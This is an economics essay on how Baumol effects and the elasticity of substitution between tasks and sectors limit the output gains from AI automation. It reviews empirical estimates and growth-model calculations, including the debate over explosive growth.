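The price and income effects have different consequences for a forecast of AI-driven growth. If AI raised productivity by 20 percent a year in every industry, relative prices would not change, so there would be no price effect. Richer people would still change what they buy, but this would not slow growth, because productivity would also be rising by 20 percent a year in the industries they turned to. The income effect slows growth only if productivity improves slowly in the industries that rich people favor. Confusing the two effects also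 distorts estimates of the elasticity of substitution between sectors. An economist who attributed the whole fall in food's share of spending to cheaper food would conclude that this elasticity is lower than it is.

Comparing quantities with spending partly separates income effects from price effects. Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, studied American industries from 1948 to 2001. Those with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices and falling relative output, while their share of spending grew. An income effect toward those industries would have raised their relative output. A price effect with an elasticity between zero and one would produce the pattern Nordhaus found, although a weaker income effect could have operated alongside it. Ngai and Pissarides cite similar evidence from comparisons between countries, where services' share varies much less in quantities than in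 spending.

The drag on growth also appears in the data. Nordhaus found that shifts between industries tended to lower overall productivity growth. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022) conclude in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* that these shifts contributed importantly to the postwar slowdown in American productivity growth.

### Farming and computers

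Farming is the usual historical example. According to Aghion's coauthor, the economist Benjamin Jones, it once made up about half of output and now makes up a couple of percent. Its share fell even as farms became far more productive. In 2018, for example, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester.

An industry with a small share of the economy adds little to overall growth, even if its productivity rises quickly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that productivity in American agriculture, counting all inputs, has grown 3.3 percent a year since 1950, compared with 1.2 percent for private business as a whole. If farming were half the economy, that rate would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth. At a 2 percent share, it adds less than 0.07 points.

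Farming is poor evidence about the size of the elasticity of substitution between sectors. Food became cheaper while people became richer, and both changes cut food's share of spending. Farming's history shows that a large industry can shrink to a small share of the economy as its productivity rises, but not how much of the decline came from lower prices rather than higher incomes.

Computers offer a cleaner test, because firms buy them for production and do not want less calculation as they grow richer. Computers' share of American business income fell from 4.3 to 3.0 percent. The direction of that change fits an elasticity below one, but its size is harder to explain. Jones puts the growth in calculations per unit of cost at more than 30 percent a year, and at that pace the price of a calculation falls about 700-fold in 25 years. If firms had kept using computers for the same tasks, an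 elasticity of 0.3 would have cut the share to less than 0.05 percent. A fall to 3.0 percent would require an elasticity of about 0.94.

So either the elasticity is close to one, or it is well below one and firms kept moving work to computers fast enough to make up most of the loss. The second seems more likely, since it would also explain the rise during the dot-com boom, when businesses were rapidly finding new uses for computers. But we can't tell which is right from the share alone.

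### What buyers want and how things are made

Farming's share depends mainly on what households want to buy, which the sector elasticity reflects, while the share of computers depends mainly on how firms make things, which the task elasticity reflects. Both elasticities produce a Baumol effect, but different events can weaken each one.

Open Philanthropy illustrates the task elasticity with a cheese sandwich. If machines make the bread and cheese very quickly but a person still assembles the sandwiches, output is limited by how fast that person works. A firm can get around such a limit by redesigning the work or the product, and it has a strong incentive to try. The limit would also disappear if customers were happy to eat the bread and cheese separately, but firms don't control that preference.

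New products can change what customers will accept as a substitute. Baumol noted that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, and that the productivity of these substitutes had risen spectacularly. Coey argues that the more the fast-growing sectors outpace the slow ones, the more inventors stand to gain from creating such substitutes. This is a reason not to treat the elasticity of substitution between sectors as constant over several decades, though housing still has no software substitute.

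Whether the task or sector elasticity matters more depends on how evenly AI automates tasks across industries. If AI did every task in publishing and none in nursing, the sector elasticity would determine how much growth slowed. If it did the same half of the tasks in every industry, all prices would fall together, so the sector elasticity would hardly matter and the task elasticity would determine the limit on growth. Forecasts usually fall between these cases, but many models include only one of the two elasticities. Some have a single consumption good, which rules out a Baumol effect between sectors by assumption.

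### Automation against the Baumol effect

Aghion and colleagues used the Baumol effect to explain how capital's share of income could stay stable through two centuries of automation, which Zeira's model could not do. They assume that machines and people are equally good at the tasks they do, and they treat the tasks as goods, so that σ, which is below one, can stand for either elasticity. With K machines, L workers and a fraction β of the tasks automated,

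capital's share ÷ labor's share = (β/(1−β))^(1/σ) · (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below one, automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while accumulating machines lowers it, which is the Baumol effect. Suppose that σ is 0.5, machines do half the tasks, and there are two machines per worker. Capital then earns half as much as labor, or a third of income. Doubling the number of machines cuts capital's share to a fifth. Automating about another 9 percent of all tasks would bring it back to a third.

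The two forces can balance indefinitely. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which makes them more productive. In the long run, output grows at that fraction divided by 1 − σ. With σ at 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 2 percent. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, capital's share of income starts at zero and settles at about a third, so labor still earns about two thirds even when almost all tasks are automated.

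In the same model, when σ is 0.5, capital's share of income settles at (g + δ)/s, where g is the growth rate, δ is the fraction of machines that wear out each year, and s is the share of output people invest. This assumes that one machine, spread over all tasks, makes one unit of output a year. With s at 21 percent and δ at 5 percent, growth of 2 percent gives capital a third of income. If AI automated 5 percent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1 percent, growth would reach 10 percent and capital would receive 71 percent of income. At 8 percent a year, growth would reach 16 percent and capital's share would approach 100 percent. Automating faster than that would not raise growth further, because people could not build machines any faster. In this model, the Baumol effect is compatible with very rapid growth as long as automation keeps moving on to new tasks.

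This balance requires automation to be the only kind of progress, but machines also improve at the tasks they already do, as when tractors replaced plows. In that case, either capital's share or the growth rate generally drifts. Aghion and colleagues show one path on which capital's share stays constant for 150 years, but growth accelerates throughout. On another, 30-year periods of automation alternate with 30-year pauses, and the economy at times combines a high capital share with slow growth, much as the United States has recently. They call that resemblance superficial and say that economists know too little about what drives automation to predict which force will dominate. Their model shows that capital's share can be stable under automation, but it doesn't explain why the share was stable.

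### The argument against explosive growth

In his 2021 Open Philanthropy report, Tom Davidson estimated about a 30 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100. Two economists who reviewed the report cited the Baumol effect as an argument against it.

The growth economist Dietrich Vollrath argued that if productivity doubles every year in one product and stands still in another that people also want, overall productivity growth eventually falls to zero. When refrigerators became cheap, people spent the money they saved on vacations, classes and surgery rather than on ten refrigerators. Vollrath accepted that explosive growth could continue if AI improved every product quickly or kept creating new kinds of product worth buying, but he found it unbelievable that AI would improve everything equally.

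Davidson replied that most people are far from having enough. Average world income is about a sixth of the American average, so growth could be very fast while everyone else caught up. This is true, but at 30 percent a year a sixfold rise takes only about seven years. He also doubted that spending on every fast-improving product would shrink. According to the Open Philanthropy report, governments are unlikely to let their spending on military technology and control of resources fall toward nothing, since they would lose power to rivals who kept spending. Vollrath conceded that rivalry works against his argument, and that people may always want better health. A few large categories of spending that never reach satiation would be enough to keep fast-improving sectors from shrinking away.

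Benjamin Jones focused more on production, arguing that many things people pay for do not scale with the number of machines. Ten times as many self-driving cars would not move a city's residents ten times as fast, and might slow them down. To illustrate such limits, he calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent.

Davidson answered that the elasticity he considered standard, two thirds, gives a fourfold rise. His figure does not allow for workers moving to the remaining tasks, which would make the rise eightfold. Jones's figure of 50 percent is possible but pessimistic, since it corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37 with no movement of workers. If workers can move freely, output at least doubles at any elasticity.

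Davidson also expected very large gains from AI doctors, lawyers and consultants before the Baumol effect became strong, but Jones saw no reason for a delay, because prices fall as soon as quantities rise. In the table, the fast sector's share starts falling at once, but output still more than doubles in the first 20 years.

How long explosive growth could last depends on the fast-growing sector's initial share of spending. Suppose productivity in that sector grows at 100 percent a year, compounded continuously, while productivity in the slow sector stays constant, and the elasticity of substitution between the sectors is 0.5. If the fast sector begins with half of spending, output growth stays above 30 percent a year for 1.7 years, and output about doubles in that time. If it begins with 90 percent, output growth stays above 30 percent for about six years, and output rises 49-fold. Jones's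 skepticism fits the first case and Davidson's optimism fits the second, though both cases assume the same elasticity.

Another reply, which circulated in online debates about AI and growth in 2025, is that AI only has to improve the slowest essential sectors fast enough, because overall growth tends toward the rate of the slowest one. AI does not have to improve every sector equally, as Vollrath's objection seems to require. If surgery and construction improved by 30 percent a year and software by 300 percent, the Baumol effect would pull overall growth down to 30 percent, which is still explosive. The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute becomes whether AI and robots can speed up the slowest work.

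The reply adds that the Baumol argument proves too much, since someone in a farming society with almost no growth could have used it to argue that 3 percent a year was impossible. Open Philanthropy makes a similar point about economists in 1750, who had never seen growth above 0.3 percent. Farming was then about half of output and improving slowly, so it looked like a sector that would hold back the rest, but its progress later sped up. Slow progress in the past is therefore weak evidence that a sector will always be slow.

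But many of today's slow sectors are slow because two centuries of mechanization failed to speed them up as it did farming and manufacturing. Jones adds that computing has become far cheaper and more widely used, yet overall growth has not accelerated. Open Philanthropy counters that the economy contains a huge number of essential tasks, none of which has yet permanently halted productivity growth. The historical record is thus consistent with slow sectors eventually speeding up or staying slow. Forecasts of explosive growth require nearly all of them to speed up within a short time, so history supports these forecasts less than the comparison with 1750 suggests.

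## What the estimates measure and what they can tell a forecaster

How much slow sectors and unautomated tasks limit growth depends on elasticities that economists can't observe directly and must infer from how firms and households responded to past price changes. Economists have estimated the capital–labor elasticity thousands of times but the task elasticity only a few times, so forecasters often use capital–labor estimates to choose a value for the task elasticity.

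### Capital and labor

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the capital–labor elasticity from 121 studies. Their best estimate of the elasticity is 0.3. The average is 0.9 if every study counts equally, which seems to support the Cobb-Douglas function and its elasticity of one.

More than half of the reduction comes from publication bias. Researchers tend to report, and journals to accept, estimates that are positive and statistically significant. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5. A precise study, with a standard error of 0.1, will usually produce a significant estimate close to 0.5. A noisy study, with a standard error of 0.5, produces a significant estimate only if that estimate is about 1 or higher, so the noisy estimates that get published are too high. Without this selection, noisy estimates would be too low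 as often as too high. Gechert and colleagues found that they tend to be too high, and correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5.

The rest of the reduction depends on which methods one trusts. Gechert and colleagues prefer comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, and studies that use the price of capital to studies that use only wages. For an ideal study with these features, they predict an elasticity of 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval extending up to 0.6. They accept that the choice of best practice is subjective.

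Estimates of the elasticity of substitution based on wages alone can mislead when workers differ in efficiency. Suppose workers in one country are twice as efficient as workers in another, earn twice the wage and produce twice as much. An economist who sees only wages and output per worker will conclude that firms responded to a doubled wage by using half as much labor for each unit of output, which implies an elasticity of one. But the data would look the same whatever the true elasticity was.

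A similar problem affects data on one country over time. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, discuss a 1965 result by Peter Diamond and Daniel McFadden that smooth series of prices and quantities cannot separate the elasticity from the direction of technical change. Suppose the ratio of machines to workers rises by 2 percent a year, and wages rise by 2 percent a year relative to the cost of capital. If technology improves machines and workers equally, the elasticity must be one. But if it improves workers by 2 percentage points a year more than machines, every elasticity fits the data equally well.

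Most studies of national time series therefore assume that the bias in technology follows a steady trend, and they estimate the elasticity from movements around it. They usually find values below one. Grossman and Oberfield object that this assumption sidesteps the problem, and that movements around the trend may show only how firms respond to temporary price changes. Firms generally respond more to lasting changes, so the long-run elasticity could be higher. One study they cite, by Robert Chirinko and Debdulal Mallick, avoids the second objection by using only slow movements in prices, and it still finds an elasticity of about 0.4 within industries.

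Another approach uses wage differences unrelated to a factory's technology. Devesh Raval (2019) compared manufacturing plants across areas where wages differ because some are more pleasant to live in, or because booms in other industries push up local pay. He found a long-run elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 within plants. Oberfield and Raval add the effect of customers moving between plants, which raises the elasticity for American manufacturing as a whole to between 0.5 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti also cite Young (2025), who fitted a production function with capital, labor and materials to American industry data and found an elasticity of about 0.4 to 0.5.

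These methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement on a value below one is more convincing than any single estimate. The best-known contrary estimate comes from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014), who compared trends across countries. If capital and labor are substitutes, labor's share of income should fall most where machine prices have fallen most. They estimated an elasticity of about 1.26 and concluded that cheaper machines explain half of the worldwide fall in labor's share. With an elasticity of 1.26, a 25 percent drop in the cost of using capital would raise capital's share from 35 percent of income to just under 38 percent.

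Glover and Short (2019), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, attributed part of Karabarbounis and Neiman's result to a missing variable, consumption growth. Karabarbounis and Neiman used the purchase price of machines in place of the rental price, which also depends on the return that savers require. After machines become cheaper, consumption rises gradually, and the required return stays high until consumption growth slows. Rental prices therefore keep falling, and income shares keep changing, after purchase prices have settled. An economist who looks only at purchase prices sees a sizable change in shares alongside a tiny change in price, and infers an elasticity of substitution too far from one. With consumption growth included, Glover and Short's average estimate was 0.973, which was not statistically distinguishable from one.

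The correction removes the case for an elasticity well above one, but 0.97 is still far from 0.3. In the earlier example with two equally weighted inputs, unlimited capital multiplies output by at most 1.35 if the elasticity is 0.3. At 0.97 the limit is more than a billionfold, which is too high to matter in practice. Grossman and Oberfield give one reason to think the cross-country figures are still too high. Cheaper capital can encourage people to get more schooling, which also raises capital's share if skilled workers are especially useful alongside machines. Neither cross-country study controls for this effect, so both may count it as substitution.

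A single capital–labor elasticity also averages over very different kinds of capital and work. *Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (Caunedo, Jaume and Keller, 2023) measures the elasticity separately for each occupation and finds large differences. *Robots and Wage Polarization* (Adachi, 2024) estimates that robots replace production workers more easily than capital goods in general do, and that a 10 percent fall in the cost of robots lowers wages in American production and transportation jobs by 1.2 percent. An average that includes warehouses and delivery trucks may therefore be a poor guide to how easily AI systems replace workers.

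Adachi's result doesn't imply that the task elasticity is high, though, since machines can replace workers easily even when tasks are strong complements.

### Tasks and occupations

Statistical agencies do not record the output of individual tasks, so economists study occupations instead. The value of 0.5 that many models use comes from *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum 2019), a study of Danish firms between 1995 and 2015. Humlum sorted the firms' workers into three groups: production workers such as welders and assemblers, tech workers such as engineers and skilled technicians, and everyone else. He then estimated how the mix of these groups within a firm changed with their relative wages.

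A firm's wages may respond to changes in its technology that the economist can't see. A firm whose engineers become more useful may hire more of them and also pay them more, which would hide the higher wage's effect on hiring. Humlum therefore relied on wages and hiring from earlier years, which cannot reflect a change in technology that the firm did not yet expect. His estimate is 0.493 with a standard error of 0.092, so the 95 percent range is roughly 0.31 to 0.67. At that estimate, if engineers' wages rise by 10 percent relative to welders', a firm employs about 5 percent fewer engineers for each welder.

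Humlum used only firms that had not adopted robots. This helps a forecaster because robots could not take over tasks in these firms when wages changed, so the estimate should be closer to the true task elasticity than one that includes such switching. But the evidence behind the standard value is thin, because he divided all work into just three groups and knew of no earlier estimate of substitution between workers' tasks inside firms.

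The main estimate on the other side comes from Burstein, Morales and Vogel (2019), *Changes in Between-Group Inequality*. To explain why the wages of more and less educated Americans diverged between 1984 and 2003, they estimated the elasticity of substitution between the output of 30 occupations at 1.81, with a 95 percent interval from 1.10 to 2.52. Allowing each occupation its own time trend gives 2.10, and using fewer groups of workers gives 1.70.

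With an elasticity of substitution of 1.81 between occupations, if computers make one occupation's output 10 percent cheaper relative to the rest, buyers use about 21 percent more of it and spend about 9 percent more on it. If tasks were equally substitutable, automated work would take a growing share of spending, and there would be no weak links.

Humlum's figure covers choices inside a firm, while Burstein and colleagues' figure covers the whole economy, where customers can also move between firms and industries. That movement raises the elasticity, but it probably can't account for the whole gap between 0.49 and 1.81. In the formula for combining plants, Humlum's 0.49 and the demand elasticity of 4 that he assumes would produce 1.81 only if shifts in demand had a weight of about 0.38. In the earlier example of two plants, the weight was less than 0.05. Firms differ more in their occupations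 than in their use of capital, which would raise the weight, but firms with very different occupations, such as law firms and welding shops, sell services that customers cannot easily substitute for each other.

Occupations are also bundles of tasks, and tasks can move between occupations. When secretaries become expensive, managers type their own letters. The firm appears to replace secretaries with managers, although it still produces letters and decisions in the same proportions. An elasticity between occupations is therefore an upper limit on the task elasticity, just as the capital–labor elasticity is. Even the estimate of 1.81 is consistent with tasks being complements, and Humlum's 0.49 may be too high for the same reason. Humlum's study seems the better guide to the task elasticity, mainly because it leaves less room for tasks to move between occupations.

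### Sectors and intermediate inputs

The lowest estimates are for the goods that industries buy from one another. Atalay (2017), in *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?*, used annual US tables of purchases between industries from 1997 to 2013. When the price of an input rose relative to an industry's other purchases, the industry spent a larger share of its budget on that input, which implies an elasticity below one. Atalay's estimates are consistently below 0.2, so if steel becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to a carmaker's other materials, the carmaker reduces its use of steel relative to those materials by less than 2 percent.

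Atalay compared one year with the next because he was studying recessions and booms. When the elasticity of substitution is low, a shock to one industry spreads to its customers. He concludes that shocks to individual industries explain 83 percent of the variation in US output growth, compared with 21 percent when all elasticities are set to one.

David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi (2019) made a similar choice in their study of how such shocks spread. According to Nakano (2021), their model gives intermediate inputs an elasticity close to zero. They assumed this value, so it does not add a second measurement to Atalay's.

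These estimates are almost certainly too low for forecasting growth over decades. A carmaker cannot redesign a car within a year, but over 20 years it can replace steel with aluminum or plastic. A forecaster who put an elasticity of 0.2 into a model of the year 2050 would assume that industries find few such alternatives.

In *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013) studied how American households divided their spending among agriculture, manufacturing and services from 1947 to 2010. They got quite different answers under two definitions of a sector.

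If a sector means a category of final purchases, a cotton shirt counts entirely as a manufactured good. On this definition, the data fit a model in which households meet basic needs first and the elasticity parameter is one. Rising income explains most of the shift in spending toward services. If a sector instead means the work done in an industry, the price of the shirt is split among the farm that grew the cotton, the factory that sewed the shirt and the shop that sold it. On this definition, the data fit an elasticity close to zero, and changes in relative prices matter much more.

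Both results describe the same purchases. A household can buy fewer shirts and more haircuts, but it can't trade less of the shop's work for more cotton in the shirt. Herrendorf and colleagues therefore warn against combining an elasticity from one definition with production data from the other.

The industry definition is the relevant one for most forecasts of AI, because automation makes the work done inside an industry cheaper. This definition implies a stronger Baumol effect than the illustrative value of 0.5 in the previous section does.

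However, estimates with only three sectors group together very different services, such as software, which AI may transform, and nursing, which it may barely affect for some time. Growth depends heavily on how easily households would replace one with the other, and these estimates don't measure that.

### How modelers choose a value

Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 for the task elasticity because the capital–labor elasticity is an upper limit on it. For that limit, they cite Gechert and colleagues' estimate of 0.3 and the estimates by Oberfield and Raval and by Young. They also check how their results change with other values.

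The argument gives good reason to reject a task elasticity near one, but it doesn't establish a value of 0.3, because it sets only an upper limit. If the capital–labor elasticity were exactly 0.3, a task elasticity of 0.3 would mean that higher wages never lead firms to automate a task, which would be an odd assumption in a model of automation. If the capital–labor elasticity were 0.6, the top of the confidence interval from Gechert and colleagues, the limit would allow a task elasticity of 0.5.

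An estimate made before firms can reassign tasks is close to the task elasticity. Studies that remove a steady trend from the data may come close to measuring this elasticity, because removing the trend also removes most of the gradual automation. If so, 0.3 is a more reasonable choice than the upper-limit argument alone suggests.

But firms also need time to change the proportions of the tasks they already do. A restaurant that wants to serve more meals with the same number of waiters may have to wait until it can enlarge its kitchen. In that case the short-run estimate is lower than the true task elasticity, so it is not an upper limit.

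Raval's plant estimates are less open to both objections. He used wage differences between plant locations, so firms have had time to adjust fully, and his figures exclude the effect of customers moving between plants. His estimates suggest that the task elasticity in American manufacturing is probably no higher than 0.5.

Korinek and colleagues choose an elasticity of 0.5 because Acemoglu and Restrepo used it in a 2022 paper, and that value goes back to Humlum. They acknowledge that estimates range from below one to above one. In their model the elasticity applies to individual pieces of work, including two pieces of the same kind. The model therefore uses a number estimated from welders, engineers and other employees of Danish firms to set how well a contract reviewed by AI can make up for one that a lawyer has yet to review. Humlum's data don't measure this, and the true value could be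 quite different.

Over a few years, the choice between 0.3 and 0.5 hardly matters. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider, AI does 30 percent of the work that people did before and automates nine tenths of that portion outright by 2030. It also cuts the cost of each piece of work by about 55 percent before any change in the price of capital. Solving their equations for an economy in which displaced workers find new jobs at once gives output 43 percent above its path without AI when the elasticity is 0.5. An elasticity of 0.3 gives 42 percent. (Their published figure is 32 percent, because it allows for the time that displaced workers spend looking for jobs.)

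Using Burstein and colleagues' value of 1.81 instead of 0.5 raises the gain to 67 percent. So a forecaster looking only a few years ahead needs to know whether the task elasticity is above one, but not whether it is 0.3 or 0.5. Over a longer period, as machine work becomes far cheaper, the choice between 0.3 and 0.5 matters more too, because the lower value sets a lower ceiling on output.

Forecasts of explosive growth also involve price changes far larger than those behind most of the estimates. Atalay studied year-to-year price changes, and Humlum ordinary changes in relative wages. Economists who use a CES function assume that the elasticity found in such data still holds when one input becomes a thousand times more abundant. They make this assumption for convenience, and there is little evidence for it.

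An elasticity estimated from small price changes may not hold for large ones. Suppose a product needs machine work and human work in equal parts, with an elasticity of 0.5. A second design needs no human work but costs five times as much at today's prices. No firm uses the second design, so every study of these firms finds 0.5, which implies a limit on output. If machine work becomes about 12 times cheaper while wages stay the same, the second design becomes cheaper, firms switch to it, and the limit disappears. Researchers could not foresee this switch using only data from a period in which machine work became 20 percent cheaper.

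The elasticity could also fall as firms use more machine work. A publisher with cheap software can run ten times as many automatic checks on a manuscript and let its editors read a little less closely, but running a thousand times as many would probably not save the editors any more time. In that case, a study of the early stage would overstate how far cheap machine work can replace human work.

Computers are the only input whose price has fallen far enough to test these possibilities, but their share of income also depends on how quickly firms found new uses for them. Existing estimates therefore support a task elasticity below one for the changes observed so far, and 0.3 to 0.5 is a sensible range for the next few years. The estimates are much weaker evidence about an economy in which machine work is hundreds of times cheaper than today.

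| Source | What it compares | Evidence | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues | Capital and labor | 121 studies | 0.9 before corrections, 0.3 after |
| Raval | Capital and labor within plants | Lasting local wage differences | 0.3–0.5 |
| Oberfield and Raval | Capital and labor in all manufacturing | Plant data, combined | 0.5–0.7 |
| Young | Capital and labor | American industries | 0.4–0.5 |
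| Karabarbounis and Neiman | Capital and labor | Trends across countries | 1.26 |
| Glover and Short | Capital and labor | Trends across countries | 0.97 |
| Humlum | Three groups of workers within firms | Danish firms, 1995–2015 | 0.49 |
| Burstein and colleagues | 30 occupations | United States, 1984–2003 | 1.81 |
| Atalay | Inputs that industries buy | Year-to-year changes, 1997–2013 | Below 0.2 |
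| Herrendorf and colleagues | Work done in three sectors | United States, 1947–2010 | Close to 0 |
| Herrendorf and colleagues | Final purchases from three sectors | United States, 1947–2010 | Close to 1, plus income effects |
| Baqaee and Farhi | Inputs that industries buy | Assumed | Close to 0 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks | Assumed, from capital–labor estimates | 0.3 |
| Korinek and colleagues | Tasks | Assumed, from Humlum | 0.5 |

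## How much output automating part of the economy can add

A forecaster can calculate how much output would rise if machines did some fixed part of today's work at no cost. The calculation needs only the task elasticity and the share of spending that now goes to that work. Machines always cost something, but assuming they don't gives an upper limit on how much progress in that work alone could add to output.

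### When nothing else changes

Jones and Tonetti derive the gain by splitting all tasks into two groups. Call the output of the tasks that machines take over X, and the output of all the others Z. Raising both sides of the CES function to the power ρ gives

Y^ρ = a·X^ρ + b·Z^ρ

where a and b are the weights of the two groups and ρ is (σ − 1)/σ. In a competitive market, the first term makes up a fraction s of the total, where s is the cost share of the tasks that machines take over. Now let X grow without limit. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks to zero and only the second term remains. Y^ρ therefore falls to 1 − s times its old value, and output itself changes by

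new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The weights have dropped out, which helps because nobody can observe them. The fraction of tasks that machines do is also hard to observe, but national accounts record spending.

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. Unlimited free software would raise output by 0.9 percent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, 2 percent at 0.5, and 6 percent at 0.75. In a May 2026 talk, Jones said that infinite software would make us "just 2% richer", which is the figure for an elasticity of 0.5. He and Tonetti now prefer 0.3.

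The 2 percent comes from the output of the publishing industry, which includes software companies but not the programmers who work for banks and carmakers. If counting them raised the share to 4 percent, the gain would still be only 4 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. A more serious omission is that free software would help firms automate other work, such as driving, and help researchers find new ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026) say in *Past Automation and Future AI*, the slides for a talk on their paper, that this calculation assumes neither happens and that their full model relaxes both assumptions.

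Their second case is cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. About two thirds of American income goes to labor, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one third. With an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by 19 percent (the paper prints 18). With 0.5 the gain would be 50 percent, and with 0.75 output would rise to 3.4 times its old level. If cognitive work were 40 percent of the economy instead of a third, the gain at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 67 percent instead of 50.

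At low elasticities, most of the gain comes from the first increases in cognitive work. At an elasticity of 0.3, doubling cognitive work raises output by 14 percent, while an unlimited amount would raise it by 19 percent. So imperfect machines aren't the reason the gain is small, and improving them further would hardly raise it.

### Moving the displaced workers

The 19 percent figure assumes that the people who used to do the cognitive work now do nothing, although their pay made up half of all wages. In practice most of them would look for other jobs.

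The simplest economy for studying such moves is one in which people do every task at first and are equally good at all of them. Say that 150 people work in it, and that machines take over the tasks of 50. If those 50 stay at home, the remaining tasks still have 100 workers. If they move, 150 people do the work that 100 did before, and its output rises by half. Total output then rises by half as well, because the machines' output is unlimited and only the remaining tasks hold the total back. In general, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers, and multiplying the earlier gain by this factor gives

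new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

The table shows the effect for a third of the economy.

| Task elasticity | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

The lower the elasticity of substitution, the more of the gain comes from workers changing jobs. At an elasticity of zero, extra cognitive work is useless without more of everything else, so automating it helps only by freeing people for other work. Similarly, Davidson's gain from automating half of all tasks rises from fourfold to eightfold once workers can move to other tasks.

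Some of the displaced workers would be worse at their new jobs. An accountant who retrains as an electrician may take years to become a good one. If the 50 who move are half as productive as the 100 already doing the remaining tasks, those tasks get 1.25 times as much effective labor, and output at an elasticity of 0.3 rises by 49 percent instead of 78.

The real economy also uses machines, whose owners receive about a third of income. If all cognitive workers moved into physical jobs, twice as many people would do physical work, but the existing machines would have to serve a larger economy. With the stock of machines fixed, output would rise by 48 percent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 and would double at 0.5. People would then invest part of their higher incomes in more machines. Once the stock had grown in proportion to output, output would be 2.7 times its starting level at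 an elasticity of 0.3 and four times at 0.5. At a saving rate of 20 percent, that adjustment would take decades.

At an elasticity of 0.3, free cognitive work adds between 19 and 170 percent to output, depending on what else adjusts. Choosing an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3 makes much less difference, raising the gain from 19 to 50 percent when nothing else adjusts. Jones and Tonetti present the 19 percent figure as a warm-up to their full model, in which workers concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. Quoting it as a forecast leaves out the largest part of the effect.

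All of these figures assume that people's skill at the remaining tasks stays fixed. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that people often use AI as a partner in a task, and that inventors have strong reasons to work on whichever tasks hold output back. This is a powerful objection because a 19 percent improvement in workers' skill at the remaining tasks would raise output as much as unlimited free cognitive work would at an elasticity of 0.3 with no workers moving between tasks. An AI system that talked novice electricians through a rewiring job might therefore add more to output than the next improvement in software. Coey accepts that suggesting such changes is much easier than modeling them.

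### Elasticities close to one

The exponent σ/(1−σ) grows very quickly as the elasticity σ approaches one, from 1 at σ = 0.5 to 3 at 0.75, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. At 0.9, unlimited cognitive work raises output 38-fold even if no displaced worker finds another job. At 0.99, unlimited software alone raises output more than sevenfold, although its share is only 2 percent.

Forecasts depend less on the elasticity than these limits do, because when the elasticity is near one, no plausible amount of progress would bring output to its limit. The next table gives output with 10 times as much cognitive work as before, 1,000 times as much, and an unlimited amount. Cognitive work again starts at a third of spending, and workers do not move.

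| Task elasticity | 10 times as much | 1,000 times as much | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.80 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 38 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 | no limit |

Ten times as much cognitive work multiplies output by 1.43 if the elasticity is 0.5 and by only 2.2 if it is 1. A thousand times as much multiplies output by 1.5 and 10, respectively. The formula for free work is a good approximation when the elasticity is 0.5 or lower and a poor one when it is 0.9.

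High elasticities of substitution are one reason some forecasts of the output gains from partial automation are so large. In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, for example, output at least doubles.

### A one-time gain and lasting growth

As long as the task elasticity is below one and people still do some essential work, the gain is finite. Skeptics of fast growth can fairly rely on this. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, cites the 19 percent figure and expects the effect on growth to look modest for years, perhaps even for a couple of decades. (It describes the automated work as half of all inputs, but 19 percent is the gain for a third. For half it would be 35 percent.)

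The post's conclusion also assumes that a change of this size will take a few decades, but the formula doesn't specify how long it will take. In the January 2026 draft of their paper, which still used an elasticity of 0.5, Jones and Tonetti observed that a 50 percent gain spread over ten years would add about 5 points a year to growth. With compounding, the figure is 4.1 points, which would roughly triple the usual growth rate of 2 percent. Over two decades, the same gain would add 2 points a year and double the growth rate.

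Their current elasticity of 0.3 gives a less dramatic result. If displaced workers stay idle, output rises 19 percent over ten years, which adds 1.8 percentage points to annual growth. If they all move and are as good at their new work, output rises 78 percent, as in the simple economy, which adds 6 points. Optimists can therefore accept a low elasticity and still expect a decade of faster growth than any rich country has had in modern times, provided that the automation takes a decade and most displaced workers find new jobs in that time.

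Explosive growth is much harder to get by automating only a fixed share of work, which can produce a short burst at most. At 30 percent growth a year, the economy would use up the 78 percent gain from automating all cognitive work in a little over two years, and the boom would then end. Within that time, machines would have to take over all cognitive work and a third of the workforce would have to change occupations.

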